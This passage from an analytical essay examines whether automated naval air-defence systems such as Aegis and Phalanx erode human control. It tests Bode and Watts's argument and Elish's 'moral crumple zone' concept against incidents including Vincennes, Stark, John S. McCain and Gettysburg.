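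Their four cases are less convincing as evidence that machines take control away from people, though the Patriot shootdowns fit the argument best. The captain of *Vincennes* acted on false reports from his own watch, but he was not passively supervising an automatic engagement. Iranian investigators reported that the crew that shot down Flight 752 had not realigned its launcher after moving it, which made the airliner appear to be on the wrong heading, and that an operator then fired without the required approval. For Flight 17, the public record does not establish what the launcher's crew saw or how far it relied on automation.

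These cases have the same limitation as the official inquiries, because all of them ended badly. Showing that control has declined would require comparing operators from different periods under similar conditions. A catalogue of features cannot provide that comparison, because a captain may almost never use a ship's automatic mode.

The longer history of naval fire control partly fills this gap and gives them some support. The Mark 1 computer took over the comparison that rangekeeper operators had made by eye, the Mark 11 weapons direction system removed a separate set of tracks, and the later Sea Wolf tracker took manual aiming away from the operator. Each change had a sensible purpose but removed a check. But the loss of checks began with director firing, before the First World War, and it has not been continuous, since later versions of Phalanx gave operators a camera to look at the target.

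The claim that the norm is unspoken is also only partly true. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has allowed supervised ship defenses to select their own targets without the usual senior review. The directive does not address whether the supervisor will have enough time and information for the supervision to matter.

Some newer evidence suggests that the practice could spread. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets and now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This would be a move from consent toward exception, in work where crews are often under less time pressure than during a missile attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The report does not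 show that the Pentagon took the idea from air defense, so it is consistent with Bode and Watts's argument but does not confirm it.

### The reply that these systems are narrow and protective

Supporters of automatic defenses reply that the weapons do a limited job and that crews need them to survive. An article in War on the Rocks gives ship self-defense as an example of a task that a machine may perform better without a human in the loop. The article also warns that human control can be an illusion that distracts people from other ways of making a weapon safe.

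This reply is strong in the case of fast missiles. A crew with three seconds to decide cannot examine the machine's choice critically, so under Bode and Watts's conditions it might have to leave the ship undefended. They acknowledge that human control will be limited in specific targeting decisions, but they want their three conditions to be firm legal boundaries. They could avoid the conflict by counting limits that the crew sets beforehand as control, but they regard control at the moment of use as decisive.

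The reply holds only if the setting really is narrow. Phalanx engages only at short range, but this did not protect *Missouri* or the navigator of *Iwo Jima*, because a friendly ship was in the line of fire. An Aegis missile reaches much farther, into airspace that may contain airliners and returning fighters. A rule that covers only fast, low aircraft near the ship is narrowly worded, but its safety depends on who else is flying there at the time.

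Lack of time also does not explain the worst mistakes in the naval record, because the crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* had time for a further check. The need for speed is a good reason to automate the last few seconds of a ship's defense, but it does not excuse poor displays, undisclosed faults or weak training when crews have time to think.

Watts seems to have accepted that these weapons will remain in service. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, he recommended that the government acknowledge how widely militaries already use them and learn from how states operate them.

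### The moral crumple zone

Bode and Watts write that air defense operators are unintentionally "set up to fail". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which blame falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system.

Elish compares the nearest operator to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where early accounts focused on the operators' errors. A light in the control room had led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

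A naval case fits her idea only if the person blamed had little control and someone with more influence over the outcome escaped most of the blame. A captain's punishment alone doesn't show this, because US Navy Regulations make a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", and navies held captains responsible for their crews' mistakes long before they had computers.

| Case | Main official criticism | Known penalties | Fit with Elish's idea |
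|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | The captain and his watch | Reprimands for the captain and the tactical action officer | Poor |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The watch's errors under stress | None | Fits the explanation, not the punishment |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | The gunnery officer and the captain | Unclear | Poor |
| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The crew, its training and the Navy's oversight | Convictions aboard ship, and dismissal of a fleet commander | Partial |
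| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The captain, his watch and other officers in the group | Undisclosed | Uncertain |

After being reprimanded, *Stark*'s captain retired and the tactical action officer left the Navy. The ship had usable defenses and both men had enough warning to prepare them, so they do not fit Elish's description of people with little control. The Japanese investigators also had good reason to fault *Yugiri*'s gunnery officer, who gave the firing order too early, regardless of what the gun could do by itself.

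The official explanation of the *Vincennes* shootdown relied heavily on the crew's psychology and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. This protected the system's reputation, much as Elish would expect. Blame of this kind usually comes with punishment, but the operators received none, and nobody lost a career over the shootdown. Rear Admiral Fogarty had recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but his superiors rejected it.

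Relatives of people killed when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 sued the US government and several companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths had resulted from combat, so it did not decide whether the system's design, including its displays, was defective. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

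The *John S. McCain* collision is the best evidence that blame can reach senior officers and the Navy itself. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering equipment. This looks like a crumple zone, with individuals taking the blame despite a weakness in the steering system's design. But the Navy also removed the commander of the Seventh Fleet after a series of accidents that year. The National Transportation Safety Board named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and listed the steering system's backup mode as a contributing factor. As a civilian agency with no responsibility for the ship, the board may have found it easier than the Navy's own investigators to criticize the Navy.

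Operators probably had the least control at the moment of firing in the accidents involving the Phalanx guns of *El Paso* and *Jarrett*. These accidents would be the best tests of Elish's idea, but no public inquiry establishes whom the Navy blamed for either. The surviving record is most complete for accidents in which a person clearly made a decision, which may make operators look more responsible across all such accidents than they were.

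On *Gettysburg*, Captain Hodges had weeks of warning about the IFF trouble and could have learned more before firing, so he deserved some of the blame. There is a stronger case for calling the sailors at the consoles a crumple zone, because investigators criticized them for relying too much on technology that the Navy was having to repair. If some of those sailors lost their qualifications because a console had failed to show a friendly reply, they would fit Elish's description closely, but not if they had ignored a visible reply. The redacted investigation does not establish which happened.
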